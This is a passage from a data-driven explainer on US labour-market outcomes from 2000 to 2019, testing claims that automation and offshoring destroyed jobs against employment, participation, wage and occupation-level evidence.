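Mishel and Bivens also checked how fast the mix of occupations was changing. They added up the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment over a decade and halved the sum, so that a worker who moves from farming to nursing counts once. The result was between 11.8% and 13.4% in each decade from 1940 to 1980, but about 6% per decade after 2000. Most of the gap remains when they leave out the collapse of farm employment. By this measure, the mix of occupations changed unusually slowly in the 2000s and 2010s, but the measure would miss disruption within an occupation, such as a machine operator's job that disappears in one state and reappears in another.

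They also argue that the steady growth in robot use from 1990 to 2007 cannot by itself explain why ordinary wages rose strongly in the late 1990s and stagnated after 2002. The years of strong wage growth were also years of rapid investment in computers and software.

The productivity argument is strong against claims of mass automation in the 2010s, but several things limit it:

- It fits the early 2000s badly. Productivity grew by 4.3% in 2002 and 3.8% in 2003, when employers were hardly hiring.
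- A national average can hide a small industry. If an industry with 2% of the economy doubled its output per hour in a decade, it would add only about 0.14 percentage points a year to national growth. The argument therefore does little against concentrated harm.
- Productivity can slow for reasons unrelated to automation. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) presents research that blames excessive layoffs in the Great Recession. That would fit the official figures, in which productivity jumped by more than 3% in both 2009 and 2010 and then did not grow at all in 2011.

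The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that rising capital per hour of work contributed 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1997 to 2005 and 0.7 points from 2005 to 2018. The lower figure makes it hard to believe that machines that barely cut costs displaced workers on a wide scale, at least in the later period. Defenders of the displacement story could also point to such machines, since they can replace people while doing little for overall efficiency, but they would still raise capital per hour.

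Showing that robots were not to blame would not show that policy was, so the policy argument needs its own evidence. There is quite a lot of evidence on weak demand. Growth in hours worked equals growth in output minus growth in productivity, so when output grows slowly, employers need few extra hours. The Economic Policy Institute's *Don’t Blame the Robots for Slow Job Growth In 2000s* attributes the scarcity of new jobs to slow output growth and adds that slow productivity growth after 2007 helped employment. Andreessen, by contrast, expects faster productivity growth to create jobs. The two claims concern different time horizons. If spending is fixed, higher productivity means fewer hours, but over time cheaper goods let people spend more on other things.

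Trade can weaken demand in a way that a new tool does not. Suppose the $50 chairs come from abroad, so all 100 chair makers lose their jobs. The $50,000 that buyers save still pays for 50 jobs at home. The other 50 jobs depend on foreigners using the $50,000 they earn to buy American goods. If they buy American bonds instead, the United States runs a trade deficit, and those jobs appear only if someone in the country borrows the money and spends it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Robots, or automation, are not the problem* lists "unbalanced globalization" among the things that hurt workers, along with declining unions and high unemployment.

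Mishel and Bivens say that policy can largely keep automation from raising unemployment. A post on the blog EconoSpeak, *Larry Mishel and Josh Bivens enlist zombie government policy ponies* (2017), objects that the displacement of workers and the investment that re-employs them are largely independent, so one can happen without the other. Mishel and Bivens would probably agree that governments often fail to fill the gap, since that failure is their main complaint. When governments do fail, a worker displaced in a slack economy is harmed by both automation and policy, and dividing the blame between them is partly a matter of choice.

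### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about which measures matter most, and the figures each side cites could all be accurate. Andreessen looks at total employment and the general level of wages. Autor and his co-authors compare employment and income in exposed places with those elsewhere. Mishel and Bivens care most about the prime-age employment rate and the pay of ordinary workers.

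Another disagreement is about the size of the losses. Mishel and Bivens accept Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimates for robots as high-quality work, but think the implied losses are small compared with those from Chinese imports, and smaller still compared with those from a recession. On imports they are much closer to Autor than to Andreessen. George allows for "painful transitions" but doesn't estimate how many people go through them or for how long, so he cannot show that the losses were minor.

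Whether local losses add up to a national one is a harder question. Mishel and Bivens distrust Acemoglu and Restrepo's national figure because cheaper goods create jobs outside the places that use robots, like the restaurant jobs outside the chair town. The national loss could therefore be smaller than the local results suggest, though this doesn't show that it was zero, especially in years when spending was weak.

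They also disagree about how far the record applies to other technologies, which matters to investors who cite it in arguments over AI. If ITIF and the Economic Policy Institute are right that automation was slow after 2005, the record employment of 2019 is weak evidence that an economy can absorb fast automation. The late 1990s are a better test because productivity grew by more than 3% a year. Wages rose broadly in that period, which supports Andreessen's view, but employers were hiring in a boom, and displaced workers had far better odds of finding another job than they would have had in 2002 or 2009.

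## Jobs, employment rates and wages from 2000 to 2019

Andreessen's line about the most jobs at the highest wages is true in some senses but not others. The United States had more jobs in 2019 than in any earlier year, and the median wage was the highest since the series began in 1979. But a smaller share of Americans had work in 2019 than in 2000, and most of the growth in the median wage came after 2014. The table compares 2019 with 2000 and 2007, the last good years before two recessions, and with 2010, near the bottom of the slump. Figures are annual averages.

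| | 2000 | 2007 | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll jobs (millions) | 132.0 | 138.0 | 130.3 | 150.9 |
| Manufacturing jobs (millions) | 17.3 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| Unemployment rate (%) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| Participation rate (%) | 67.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| Employment rate, age 16 and over (%) | 64.4 | 63.0 | 58.5 | 60.8 |
| Prime-age employment rate (%) | 81.5 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 80.0 |

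The job totals for 2010 and 2019 come from *Nonagricultural Employment* (2020), a government table. Those for 2000 and 2007 are averages of the monthly counts in the Economic Policy Institute's *The labor market continues to improve in 2019 as women surpass men* (2020). The factory figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Job market remains tight in 2019* (Edwards and Smith, 2020) gives quarterly figures for unemployment, participation and the overall employment rate. The prime-age rates are from *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data site.

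### The number of jobs

Employers had 18.9 million more jobs on their payrolls in 2019 than in 2000, a rise of 14%. All of that growth came after 2010, when there were 1.7 million fewer jobs than a decade earlier. *Employment by major industry sector*, a government table that also counts farm workers and the self-employed, shows a loss of 3.2 million from 2000 to 2010. Goods-producing industries lost 6.9 million wage and salary jobs in that decade, while services gained 4.9 million.

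The job totals for 2010 and 2019 are equally bad tests of the outsourcing warnings. The 2010 total made the warnings look right because the Great Recession had just destroyed millions of jobs for other reasons. The 2019 total came after ten years of expansion.

Record highs in employment are also common. Employment reached a clear new high in nine of the 19 years after 2000 (2005 to 2007 and 2014 to 2019), according to a slightly wider Bureau of Labor Statistics series that adds people who work in private households. In December 2025 the bureau counted 159.5 million payroll jobs, about 7.5 million more than in December 2019.

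In 2019, manufacturing employment was far below its record high. The sector lost 5.8 million jobs between 2000 and 2010 and had regained only 1.3 million of them by 2019. Its share of payroll jobs fell from 13% to 8.5%. More than half of the loss, 3.4 million jobs, came before the Great Recession. Factories kept cutting jobs between 2003 and 2007, even as total employment grew by more than 7 million.

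National employment looked healthy in 2006 partly because the housing boom hid the loss of manufacturing jobs. Abraham and Kearney (2020), in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, the published version of their 2018 paper, describe research by the economists Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo, who found that jobs tied to housing made up for almost all the manufacturing losses between 2000 and 2007. Factories kept losing jobs after the boom ended, and the researchers attribute about 40% of the fall in employment from 2007 to 2011 to the decline in manufacturing.

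### Low unemployment with fewer people in work

In the last quarter of 2019 the unemployment rate was 3.5%, the lowest since 1969 and lower than the 4.0% of early 2000. The employment rate was 61.0%, against 64.6% in early 2000. The whole difference comes from participation, as the identity from the first section shows:

$$\text{early 2000: } 67.3\% \times (1 - 0.040) = 64.6\%$$

$$\text{late 2019: } 63.2\% \times (1 - 0.035) = 61.0\%$$

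If labor force participation had stayed at 67.3%, the low unemployment of late 2019 would have meant an employment rate of 64.9%, higher than in 2000. Instead, many more adults were neither working nor looking for work.

By Edwards and Smith's figures, 158.6 million people had jobs in late 2019, which implies an adult population of about 260 million. At the employment rate of early 2000, 168 million would have had jobs, 9.4 million more than did. That difference is not a count of lost jobs, because the population was also aging.

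In February 2000, near the end of the 1990s expansion, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2000) published a note titled *Labor force and employment rates at highs*. In 2019, the number of people in work was at a high, but the employment rate was not.

The prime-age employment rate, which covers people aged 25 to 54, removes most of the effect of aging. It peaked at 81.9% in April 2000, fell to 74.8% in December 2009, and rose to 80.4% by December 2019. This age group made up about 49% of adults, or 127 million people, so the remaining 1.5-point gap was about 1.9 million people. That is much smaller than 9.4 million, but still substantial for the eleventh year of an expansion.

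Whether it counts as a loss depends on the benchmark year. There was no gap compared with 2007, when the annual average was 79.9%, against 80.0% in 2019. The Economic Policy Institute's *What to watch on jobs day* argues for using 2000 because almost every measure of the labour market was already weaker by 2007. A sceptic could reply that 2000 was the peak of an exceptional boom, which no economy could be expected to sustain.

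Later figures weaken that reply a little. Axios (2023) reported a prime-age employment rate of 80.9% in June 2023, the highest since April 2001, with women's employment at a record, so the economy had not reached its limit in 2019. Wage growth also suggested this at the time, as annual growth in average hourly earnings slowed from 3.4% in February 2019 to 2.9% in December, before adjusting for prices. Employers who had run out of people to hire would probably have been raising pay faster. Even so, the annual prime-age rate was 80.7% in 2024, below the 81.5% of 2000.

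The annual prime-age employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points between 2000 and 2007 and by another 4.8 points by 2010, then rose by 4.9 points by 2019. That left it about as far below its 2000 level as it had been in 2007, just before the Great Recession.

Weak demand, which Mishel and Bivens favour as the explanation, fits the collapse and recovery in employment after 2007 very well. Millions of people who had stopped working came back once employers wanted them, which is hard to explain if machines had made their labour useless. Weak demand fits the drop in employment between 2000 and 2007 less well. By 2007 the economy had been growing for six years and unemployment was under 5%, yet a smaller share of prime-age adults had jobs than in 2000. Chinese imports also grew fastest during those years.

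The timing of the decline doesn't establish its cause. Abraham and Kearney note that employment among men aged 25 to 54 began to fall as early as 1970, long before Chinese imports or offshored office work mattered. Women's employment rose from the late 1960s until about the end of the century. If that rise had levelled off on its own, the fall among men would have started to pull down the combined employment rate around 2000 even without a new shock.

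Employment also stayed low in some places well into the national recovery. Abraham and Kearney cite work by the economist Danny Yagan, who compared areas that the Great Recession hit hard with areas that it hit less. For each extra percentage point of unemployment in 2007–09, an area's employment rate was 0.3 percentage points lower in 2015. They caution that this could reflect either lasting damage from the recession or the continuing effect of whatever weakened those areas in the first place.

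### How much of the fall was aging

Because the overall employment rate is a weighted average of the rates for each age group, simple arithmetic can separate the effect of aging from the effect of lower rates at a given age. Write $s_i$ for group $i$'s share of adults, $e_i$ for its employment rate, $e$ for the overall rate, and $\Delta$ for the change between two years. With $s_i$, $e_i$ and $e$ measured in the first year, the change in the overall rate splits into three sums:

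$$\Delta e = \sum_i s_i\,\Delta e_i \;+\; \sum_i (e_i - e)\,\Delta s_i \;+\; \sum_i \Delta s_i\,\Delta e_i$$

The first sum is the effect of changing rates within groups, and the second is the effect of the changing population mix. The third is an interaction, which is positive when the groups that grow are also those whose rates rise.

Abraham and Kearney apply this to the fall in the annual employment rate from 64.3% in 1999 to 60.4% in 2018, a drop of 3.8 points before rounding. They use 26 groups defined by age and sex, but six broad age groups from their data give nearly the same answer and are easier to follow. The last two columns are in percentage points of the overall rate.

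| Age | Share of adults, 1999 → 2018 (%) | Employment rate, 1999 → 2018 (%) | Effect of changed rate | Effect of changed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 16.4 → 14.7 | 59.0 → 50.5 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| 25–34 | 18.3 → 17.3 | 81.3 → 79.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 35–44 | 21.5 → 15.7 | 82.3 → 80.4 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| 45–54 | 17.1 → 16.0 | 80.5 → 78.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 55–64 | 11.1 → 16.3 | 57.7 → 63.1 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
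| 65 and over | 15.6 → 19.9 | 11.9 → 18.9 | +1.1 | −2.3 |
| All | | 64.3 → 60.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |

For example, the employment rate of 16-to-24-year-olds, who were 16.4% of adults, fell by 8.5 points, which lowered the overall rate by about 1.4 points. People aged 65 and over became more likely to work, which raised the overall rate by 1.1 points. But their share of adults grew by 4.3 points, and because their employment rate in 1999 was 52 points below the average, this growth lowered the overall rate by 2.3 points. The interaction adds back 0.9 points, and the total change is −3.8 points.

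Abraham and Kearney's finer groups give these results:

- The changing mix of ages lowered the rate by 3.8 points.
- Falling rates among people aged 16 to 54 lowered it by 2.7 points.
- Rising rates among people aged 55 and over raised it by 1.6 points.
- The interaction raised it by 1.0 point.

Aging alone would have produced the entire fall in the employment rate. If Americans of each age and sex had worked at their 1999 rates, about as many people would have had jobs in 2018 as actually did. Older people were more likely to have jobs than in 1999 and younger people were less likely to, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

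People under 25 account for about 1.6 points of the 2.7-point decline, and most of that comes from students. The share of students aged 16 to 24 with a job fell from 44% to 33%, while the rate for people of the same age who had left school fell by only 2 points. Fewer working students could mean weaker demand for their labour or more time spent on schoolwork, so this part of the decline is not clear evidence of harm. The decline among 25-to-54-year-olds, which accounts for about 1.1 points, is more worrying.

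The population became better educated as well as older, and better-educated people are more likely to work. When Abraham and Kearney sort people by education as well as age and sex, the changing population mix explains less of the decline, only 2.6 points. Falling employment rates among people aged 16 to 54 account for 3.2 points, and rising rates among older people offset 0.9. On this version, 1.2 points of the fall, or about 3 million people, remain after allowing for the population mix.

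The employment rate fell most for people without a degree. Among high-school graduates aged 35 to 44, it fell from 81% to 75%, while among college graduates of the same age it fell from 88% to 87%. Among women in that age group with only a high-school diploma, it fell by 9 percentage points.

Which version is better depends on why graduates work more. If education itself makes people more employable, the better-educated workforce of 2018 should have had a higher employment rate, and the shortfall of 3 million is real. But the share of 35-to-44-year-olds who stopped at high school fell from about a third to a quarter over the period. If the people who went on to college were those most likely to hold a job anyway, the employment rate of those who stopped at high school would have fallen even with no change in demand. The truth is probably between the two versions, and in both, prime-age adults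 were less likely to work than in 1999.

Weaker demand for workers should lower both pay and employment, whereas people losing interest in working should raise pay. Abraham and Kearney cite the economist Robert Moffitt, who found that falling wages could explain much of the drop in employment from 1999 to 2007 for men, married women and unmarried women without children. This points toward weaker demand as a cause. Abraham and Kearney rank Chinese imports and robots as the top causes, though their totals rest on scaling up local estimates.

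### Wages in the middle, at the bottom and at the top

A record real wage is a better achievement than a record number of jobs, because population growth tends to raise the number of jobs but doesn't automatically raise real wages. By the Economic Policy Institute's figures, the real hourly compensation of production and other non-supervisory workers in private companies did not pass its 1978 peak until 2002, so Andreessen's claim about wages could easily have been false.

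For the median it is true. The Economic Policy Institute's *Cumulative change in real hourly wages of workers, by wage percentile, 1979–2019* reports wages relative to their 1979 level. The median was 6.6% above that level in 2000, 7.4% above it in 2014 and 15.1% above it in 2019, the highest in the series. Growth between two years comes from dividing one level by the other:

$$\frac{1.151}{1.066} - 1 = 8.0\% \text{ for 2000–2019}, \qquad \frac{1.074}{1.066} - 1 = 0.8\% \text{ for 2000–2014}$$

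The same calculation gives the rest of this table. A worker at the 10th percentile earns more than 10% of workers and less than the other 90%. Dollar figures are in 2019 prices.

| Percentile | Hourly wage, 2000 | Hourly wage, 2019 | Growth 2000–2014 | Growth 2014–2019 | Growth 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $9.09 | $10.07 | 1.1% | 9.7% | 10.8% |
| 50th (median) | $17.89 | $19.33 | 0.8% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
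| 90th | $40.17 | $48.08 | 9.5% | 9.3% | 19.7% |
| 95th | $51.37 | $67.14 | 11.6% | 17.1% | 30.7% |

The median hourly wage rose $1.44 over 19 years, about 0.4% a year, and nearly nine-tenths of the increase came after 2014. The 95th-percentile figures are the least certain. For privacy, the survey records all weekly pay above $2,884.61 as exactly that amount, so the institute must estimate some of the growth at the top.

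A recession can distort pay figures. The median wage rose by 2.3% in 2009, while employers were cutting an average of 421,000 jobs a month. Probably few of them were giving raises. Low-paid workers probably lost their jobs in larger numbers and dropped out of the figures, as in the five-worker example in the first section. The median then fell back, and by 2012 it was only 0.3% higher than in 2000.

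Unemployment fell from 9.9% at the end of 2009 to 5.7% at the end of 2014 and 3.5% at the end of 2019. The Economic Policy Institute finds that the median wage grew steadily in only ten of the 40 years from 1979, all of them in the late 1990s or after 2014. Unemployment was low in both periods, but productivity grew fast in the first and slowly in the second, so fast technical progress does not seem to have been necessary for raises in the later 2010s. This favours the view that workers gain when employers compete for them, whatever the reason labour is scarce.

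Minimum wage increases also seem to have raised pay at the bottom. Between 2013 and 2019, the 10th-percentile wage rose by 17.6% in states that raised their minimum wage and by 9.3% in the others. Low-paid workers gained even in states without increases, but the difference suggests that the increases added a good deal. It could also reflect stronger economies in the states that passed them.

Not all wages were at a record high in 2019. Wages at the 10th and 90th percentiles were slightly lower than in 2018, although one-year changes are often noise. More seriously, the Economic Policy Institute reports that the lower-paid half of college graduates earned less in 2019 than in 2000. So did Black workers with some college but no four-year degree, while men of all races with that education had only just returned to their 2000 pay. The wage gap between Black and white workers of similar age, education,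 sex and region grew from 10.2% to 14.9%.

The median woman's wage rose by 13.3% between 2000 and 2019, and the median man's rose by 3.4%. In 2014 the median man earned 3.5% less than in 2000. About three-quarters of his gain over the whole period came in 2019 alone, and a single year's figure may not be reliable. Men held most of the factory jobs that disappeared, so losses from trade and robots would be most likely to appear in their wages.

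It is unclear whether the median man's wage reached a record at any point in these years, because the answer depends on how inflation is measured. The Congressional Research Service, using the standard consumer price index, estimates that the median man's wage in 2019 was 3.0% below its 1979 level. The Economic Policy Institute uses a research version of the index that applies current methods to past prices. That version rose by 3.0% a year, compared with 3.2% for the standard index. Over 40 years the difference adds up to about 8%, enough to turn a 3% loss into a gain of roughly 5%.

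These figures follow positions in the wage distribution, and people move between positions. A flat median from 2000 to 2014 means that a worker in the middle in 2014 was paid about the same as a different worker in the middle in 2000. As the Congressional Research Service points out, someone who earned the median in 2000 could still have had raises over those 14 years. Many workers earn more as they gain experience.

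### The price index and benefits

The 8% figure is at the low end of the plausible range. With the slower-rising index for personal consumption spending, the Economic Policy Institute's series gives this:

| Real growth of the median wage | Consumer price index | Personal consumption index |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| 2014–2019 | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 2000–2019 | 8.0% | 14.8% |

The choice of price index nearly doubles the total gain. It also makes growth before 2014 look slow instead of stagnant, since those years then account for almost 40% of the gain. President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers argued in 2018 that the consumer price index overstates inflation, while the institute defends it as the measure that the Census Bureau uses for incomes. Even on the index that shows more growth, the typical worker's wage rose only 0.7% a year, while wages at the 95th percentile rose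 by 39% in total.

Between 2000 and 2018, the median wage grew by 7.0% and median compensation, which includes benefits, grew by 8.0%. Counting benefits therefore adds little to the growth of pay, even though they make up about 30% of what employers spend on the average worker and health insurance costs rose quickly.

Benefits offset some of the fall in wages around the recession, but estimates differ on how much. The Congressional Research Service cites a government study that found the median wage fell between 2007 and 2014 while median total compensation showed no statistically significant change, mainly because health insurance became more expensive. The Economic Policy Institute's figures show median compensation falling by about 2% in those years, almost as much as wages. Higher premiums add to compensation only for workers who have insurance through their job, and among the middle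 fifth of the wage distribution that share fell from 75% in 1979 to 59% in 2017.

Average compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, grew by 15.6% between 2000 and 2018, about twice as fast as median compensation.

Measured from 2000, well-paid workers just below the top 1% of earners gained the most from the extra growth. Between 2000 and 2018, annual wages rose by 5% for the top 1% and by 7% for the bottom 90%. The top 1% had done extremely well in the late 1990s, so 2000 is a high starting point for them.

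### Labour's share of income

Workers' pay can grow even as their share of the economy's income falls. The labour share is total compensation divided by total income, or equivalently, compensation per hour divided by output per hour. It therefore falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than productivity.

The Economic Policy Institute's data allow a rough calculation for 2000–2018. Output per hour, after allowing for the wear and tear of equipment and buildings, grew by 26.3%. Average hourly compensation grew by 17.3% when adjusted for the prices of what workers produce, which is the right adjustment for this comparison. The labour share therefore changed by a factor of

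$$\frac{1.173}{1.263} \approx 0.93$$

Workers' share of income fell by about 7% between 2000 and 2018. If they had received 65 cents of each dollar of income in 2000, they would have received a little over 60 cents in 2018. If the share had stayed constant, average compensation in 2018 would have been about 8% higher than it was.

The share fell until 2014, with about half of the fall coming between 2000 and 2007. Starting from 2000 again makes the fall look larger, because pay had grown faster than productivity in the boom of the late 1990s. Measured from 1997, the fall is only about 4%.

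Displacement by machines and weaker unions both lower the labour share, so its fall is consistent with both Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation and that of Mishel and Bivens. But pay rose more slowly than productivity, which is evidence against Andreessen's claim that the two rise together.

### The world as a whole

Andreessen's June 2023 essay makes the claim about the whole world. The world's population grew by about 1.6 billion between 2000 and 2019, so a record number of people in work was almost certain. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimates that the share of the world's adults in work fell over the same period. Some of the decline is due to aging, and some is due to more young people staying in school, which is good news. The agency also estimates that average real wages rose in the years before the pandemic, with much of the growth coming from China.

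World totals are a poor test of the outsourcing scare. Americans in the 2000s worried about losing their jobs to people in other countries, and the global figures would look good even if that had happened on a large scale. If a company moves 1,000 jobs from Ohio to Guangdong, the number of jobs in the world doesn't change. If the Chinese workers then get raises, the world's average wage goes up.

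### Which versions of the claim hold

| Version of the claim about 2019 | Does it hold? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More American jobs than ever | Yes | 150.9 million payroll jobs, against 132.0 million in 2000 |
| More American factory jobs than ever | No | 12.8 million, against 17.3 million in 2000 |
| The lowest unemployment ever | No, but the lowest since 1969 | 3.5% in late 2019 |
| The highest share of American adults in work | No, mostly because of aging | 61.0% in late 2019, against 64.6% in early 2000 |
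| The highest share of prime-age Americans in work | No, though level with 2007 | 80.4% in December 2019, against 81.9% in April 2000 |
| The highest median wage | Yes, in a series that starts in 1979 | Up 8% since 2000, or 15% with the slower-rising price index |
| Steady wage growth for the typical worker through both scares | No | Up 0.8% from 2000 to 2014 and 7.2% from 2014 to 2019 |
| Record wages for every group | No | The lower-paid half of college graduates earned less than in 2000 |
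| Pay that kept up with productivity | No | The labour share of income fell by about 7% from 2000 to 2018 |
| More people in work worldwide than ever | Yes, almost automatically | Population growth of about 1.6 billion |
| The highest share of the world's adults in work | No | Lower than in 2000 |
| The highest average wage worldwide | Probably | Rising real wages before the pandemic, with China a large part of the growth |

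## Offshored office work, the internet and the occupations named as at risk

National totals cannot show what happened to the particular jobs named as at risk. Most of those jobs still existed in 2019. The number of programmers and telemarketers had fallen sharply, but the number of customer service staff, whom many people expected call centres in India to replace, had grown much faster than the workforce as a whole. This is enough to dismiss the most alarming headlines, but it doesn't show how many people these occupations would have employed without offshoring and new software, or what happened to the workers who had to leave them.

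### Blinder's list after ten years

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, used a large Census Bureau survey to compare Blinder's offshorability scores with the growth of 414 occupations over the following decade. The occupations Blinder rated most offshorable grew about as fast as those he rated least offshorable. Ozimek found no statistically significant link between offshorability and growth, whether or not he weighted occupations by size, or when he excluded the jobs Blinder considered immovable or the occupations whose codes matched badly.

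*The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a breakdown by Ben Casselman of the New York Times of the jobs that Blinder called highly offshorable. Of the 26 occupations in this group for which Ozimek had data, 15 gained jobs, including actuaries, and 11 lost jobs, including data entry. Together the 26 lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. Blinder had counted 8.2 million workers in the whole group, so even if these occupations employed only half of them, the loss was under 5%. The next group down, which Blinder called simply "offshorable", gained more than 1.5 million jobs. It includes most factory work, and factories were cutting jobs, so its office jobs probably grew by more than 1.5 million.

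Ozimek thinks employers did move some of this work out of the office, but mostly kept it in the country. Blinder's questions measure whether someone can do a job at a distance, and employers can fill such a job in Ohio as easily as in India. The share of workers who worked at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017. Over the last decade of that period, it rose most in the occupations with the highest offshorability scores.

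He was chief economist of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers that earns money when companies hire remotely. Anyone can repeat the test of Blinder's list with Blinder's scores and the census data, so it doesn't depend on Upwork. The claim that Americans can compete with foreign workers rests more on Upwork's records, which show that its American clients hire more freelancers from the United States than from any other country. Those clients may be unusual. A bank that wants 2,000 staff in Bangalore will open an office there or sign a contract with an Indian supplier, and neither would appear in Upwork's data.

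Remote work also explains only a small part of what happened. Blinder rated more than a fifth of American jobs as offshorable, but only about one worker in twenty worked at home in 2017, so most people in offshorable occupations must still have been going to a workplace in the United States. *Do multinational firms export jobs?* (Oldenski 2019), a review of the research, offers a better explanation. American companies tend to send their most routine tasks abroad and keep the work that needs judgment and communication. Just as workers in India can serve American customers, Americans can serve customers abroad, so the United States exports services in some of the occupations on Blinder's list.

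### Frey and Osborne's list

Economists have checked Frey and Osborne's probabilities more often than Blinder's scores. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, compared them with the growth of 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018. With $p$ for the probability that Frey and Osborne gave an occupation, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{employment growth, 2013–18 (\%)} = 13.0 - 6.6\,p$$

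On the fitted line, an occupation with no risk of automation would have grown by 13%, and one certain to be automatable by 6.4%. The difference is statistically significant, but the probabilities account for only about 2% of the variation in growth between occupations. Jobs with a probability above 0.7, the group counted in the 47% headline figure, grew by about 7.4% in five years, against 10.9% for the rest.

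The link faded when they also sorted occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or mental, as economists had done since the early 2000s. The 6.6 points shrank to 2.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Routine mental work, mostly office and sales jobs, grew by only about 1%, while the other groups grew by 11% to 12%. Computers had probably been holding back hiring in routine office work for years, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities added almost nothing to what the older classification already predicted.

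Frey and Osborne's list also clearly misjudged some occupations. Personal care aides got a high probability of automation, but their number nearly doubled in five years, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. Coelli and Borland trace part of the problem to the labels that Frey and Osborne's experts assigned by hand. Frey and Osborne had picked dexterity as something machines lacked, yet jobs that need more dexterity received higher probabilities of automation.

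Jobs at high risk of automation may always have grown slowly for reasons unrelated to new technology, so *Will AI replace your job?*, a 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article by Wynne and Derr, compared each occupation with its own past. If a new wave of automation had arrived, growth should have slowed more in high-risk jobs than in others between 2003–13 and 2013–23, but it did not. Nor did high-risk jobs tend to fall short of the government's ten-year employment projections. This is a better test of a new wave than simply comparing growth rates, though the Great Recession distorts the earlier decade and the pandemic the later one.

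In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, Handel (2026) used data for 2010 to 2023 and also found little sign of mass displacement or a break with earlier trends. The government's projections of gradual change fitted the data far better than predictions of mass job loss.

*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), an OECD study of 21 countries, shows the biggest gap in job growth between risky and safe occupations. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made its own risk estimates from the same survey of workers' tasks that Arntz and colleagues used. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. But countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth overall. Work shifted away from risky occupations with no sign that total employment suffered, as both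 Andreessen and Autor would expect.

The shift seems to have made risky jobs a little less stable. For every 10 points of extra risk, the time that workers had spent with their employer fell by 0.8%, or about a month over seven years, and the effect was largest for older workers. People with little education were concentrated in the riskier jobs, but their employment rate held up as well as that of other groups. The OECD attributes this to their falling numbers, since their share of the working-age population dropped by 4 points. As with the American list, an occupation's risk score did not always predict whether it would grow or shrink. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, at 50%, but were the second-fastest-growing group.

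Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, extended the test of Frey and Osborne's list to 2019–24. High- and moderate-risk occupations did worse than low-risk ones, while wages rose in all three groups. The pandemic fell within those years and hit many at-risk jobs, such as restaurant work, for reasons other than automation.

These results conflict less than they seem to. High-risk jobs grew more slowly than others, but they were already growing slowly before anyone published the list. The warnings matched a long decline in routine work fairly well, but that decline did not speed up as predicted, at least up to 2019.

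### Which named jobs shrank

Handel's 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples. Their combined employment grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than total employment. The table shows some of these occupations. Its 1999–2009 and 2008–18 columns come from slightly different official counts, since only the later one includes the self-employed.

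| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 (thousands) | Jobs in 2018 (thousands) | Change 1999–2009 | Change 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,252 | 2,973 | +22.7% | +32.0% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,227 | 4,184 | +35.1% | +29.7% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 302 | 343 | +40.3% | +13.7% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,798 | 1,959 | −0.5% | +8.9% |
| Cashiers | 3,550 | 3,649 | +8.8% | +2.8% |
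| Loan officers | 328 | 316 | +49.0% | −3.5% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 168 | 134 | −35.9% | −20.5% |
| Computer programmers | 427 | 250 | −30.4% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | 342 | 168 | −36.6% | −50.9% |
| All occupations | 150,930 | 160,959 | +10.5% | +6.6% |

Programmers and telemarketers were on Blinder's list of movable jobs, and together they lost about 350,000 jobs in the second period. Programmer jobs began to decline during the outsourcing scare, so people who worried about that occupation in 2003 were right. These counts cannot show whether foreign programmers, better software tools or changes in job titles were responsible. The government also revised its occupation codes in 2010, which may account for some of the fall.

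Few occupations shrink by 25% a decade, a rate that leaves $0.75^2 = 56\%$ of their jobs after 20 years. That is roughly the loss people imagined when they read that 47% of jobs were at risk. Between 1999 and 2018, about 15% of occupations shrank that fast. They were mostly small and had held only 9% of all jobs in 1999.

### Growing, but more slowly than it might have

None of these tests can measure the jobs that offshoring or software prevented. Suppose the number of accountants would have grown by 20% in a decade, but offshoring cut that growth to 8%, the same as for janitors, whose work can't be sent abroad. A chart of growth against offshorability would still show no link. This is a realistic worry, because cheap computing and fast connections raised demand for office work while also making it easier to move.

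Blinder's top 26 occupations plausibly had at most 8.2 million jobs in 2008. Had they grown by 6.6% by 2018, as total employment did, they would have added up to about 540,000 jobs. Instead they lost up to 200,000, a shortfall of up to 740,000, or about 0.5% of all American jobs. Some of that shortfall must come from software, since data entry and telemarketing were easy to automate as well as to move offshore. But the true shortfall would be larger if these occupations would otherwise have grown faster than average.

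Shop and clerical jobs might also have grown slowly because of the recession or changes in what people buy, in which case a risk score that predicted slow growth would be right only by coincidence.

Job counts also miss what happens to the people who were laid off, so economists have to follow individual workers.

### Office workers competing with China and India

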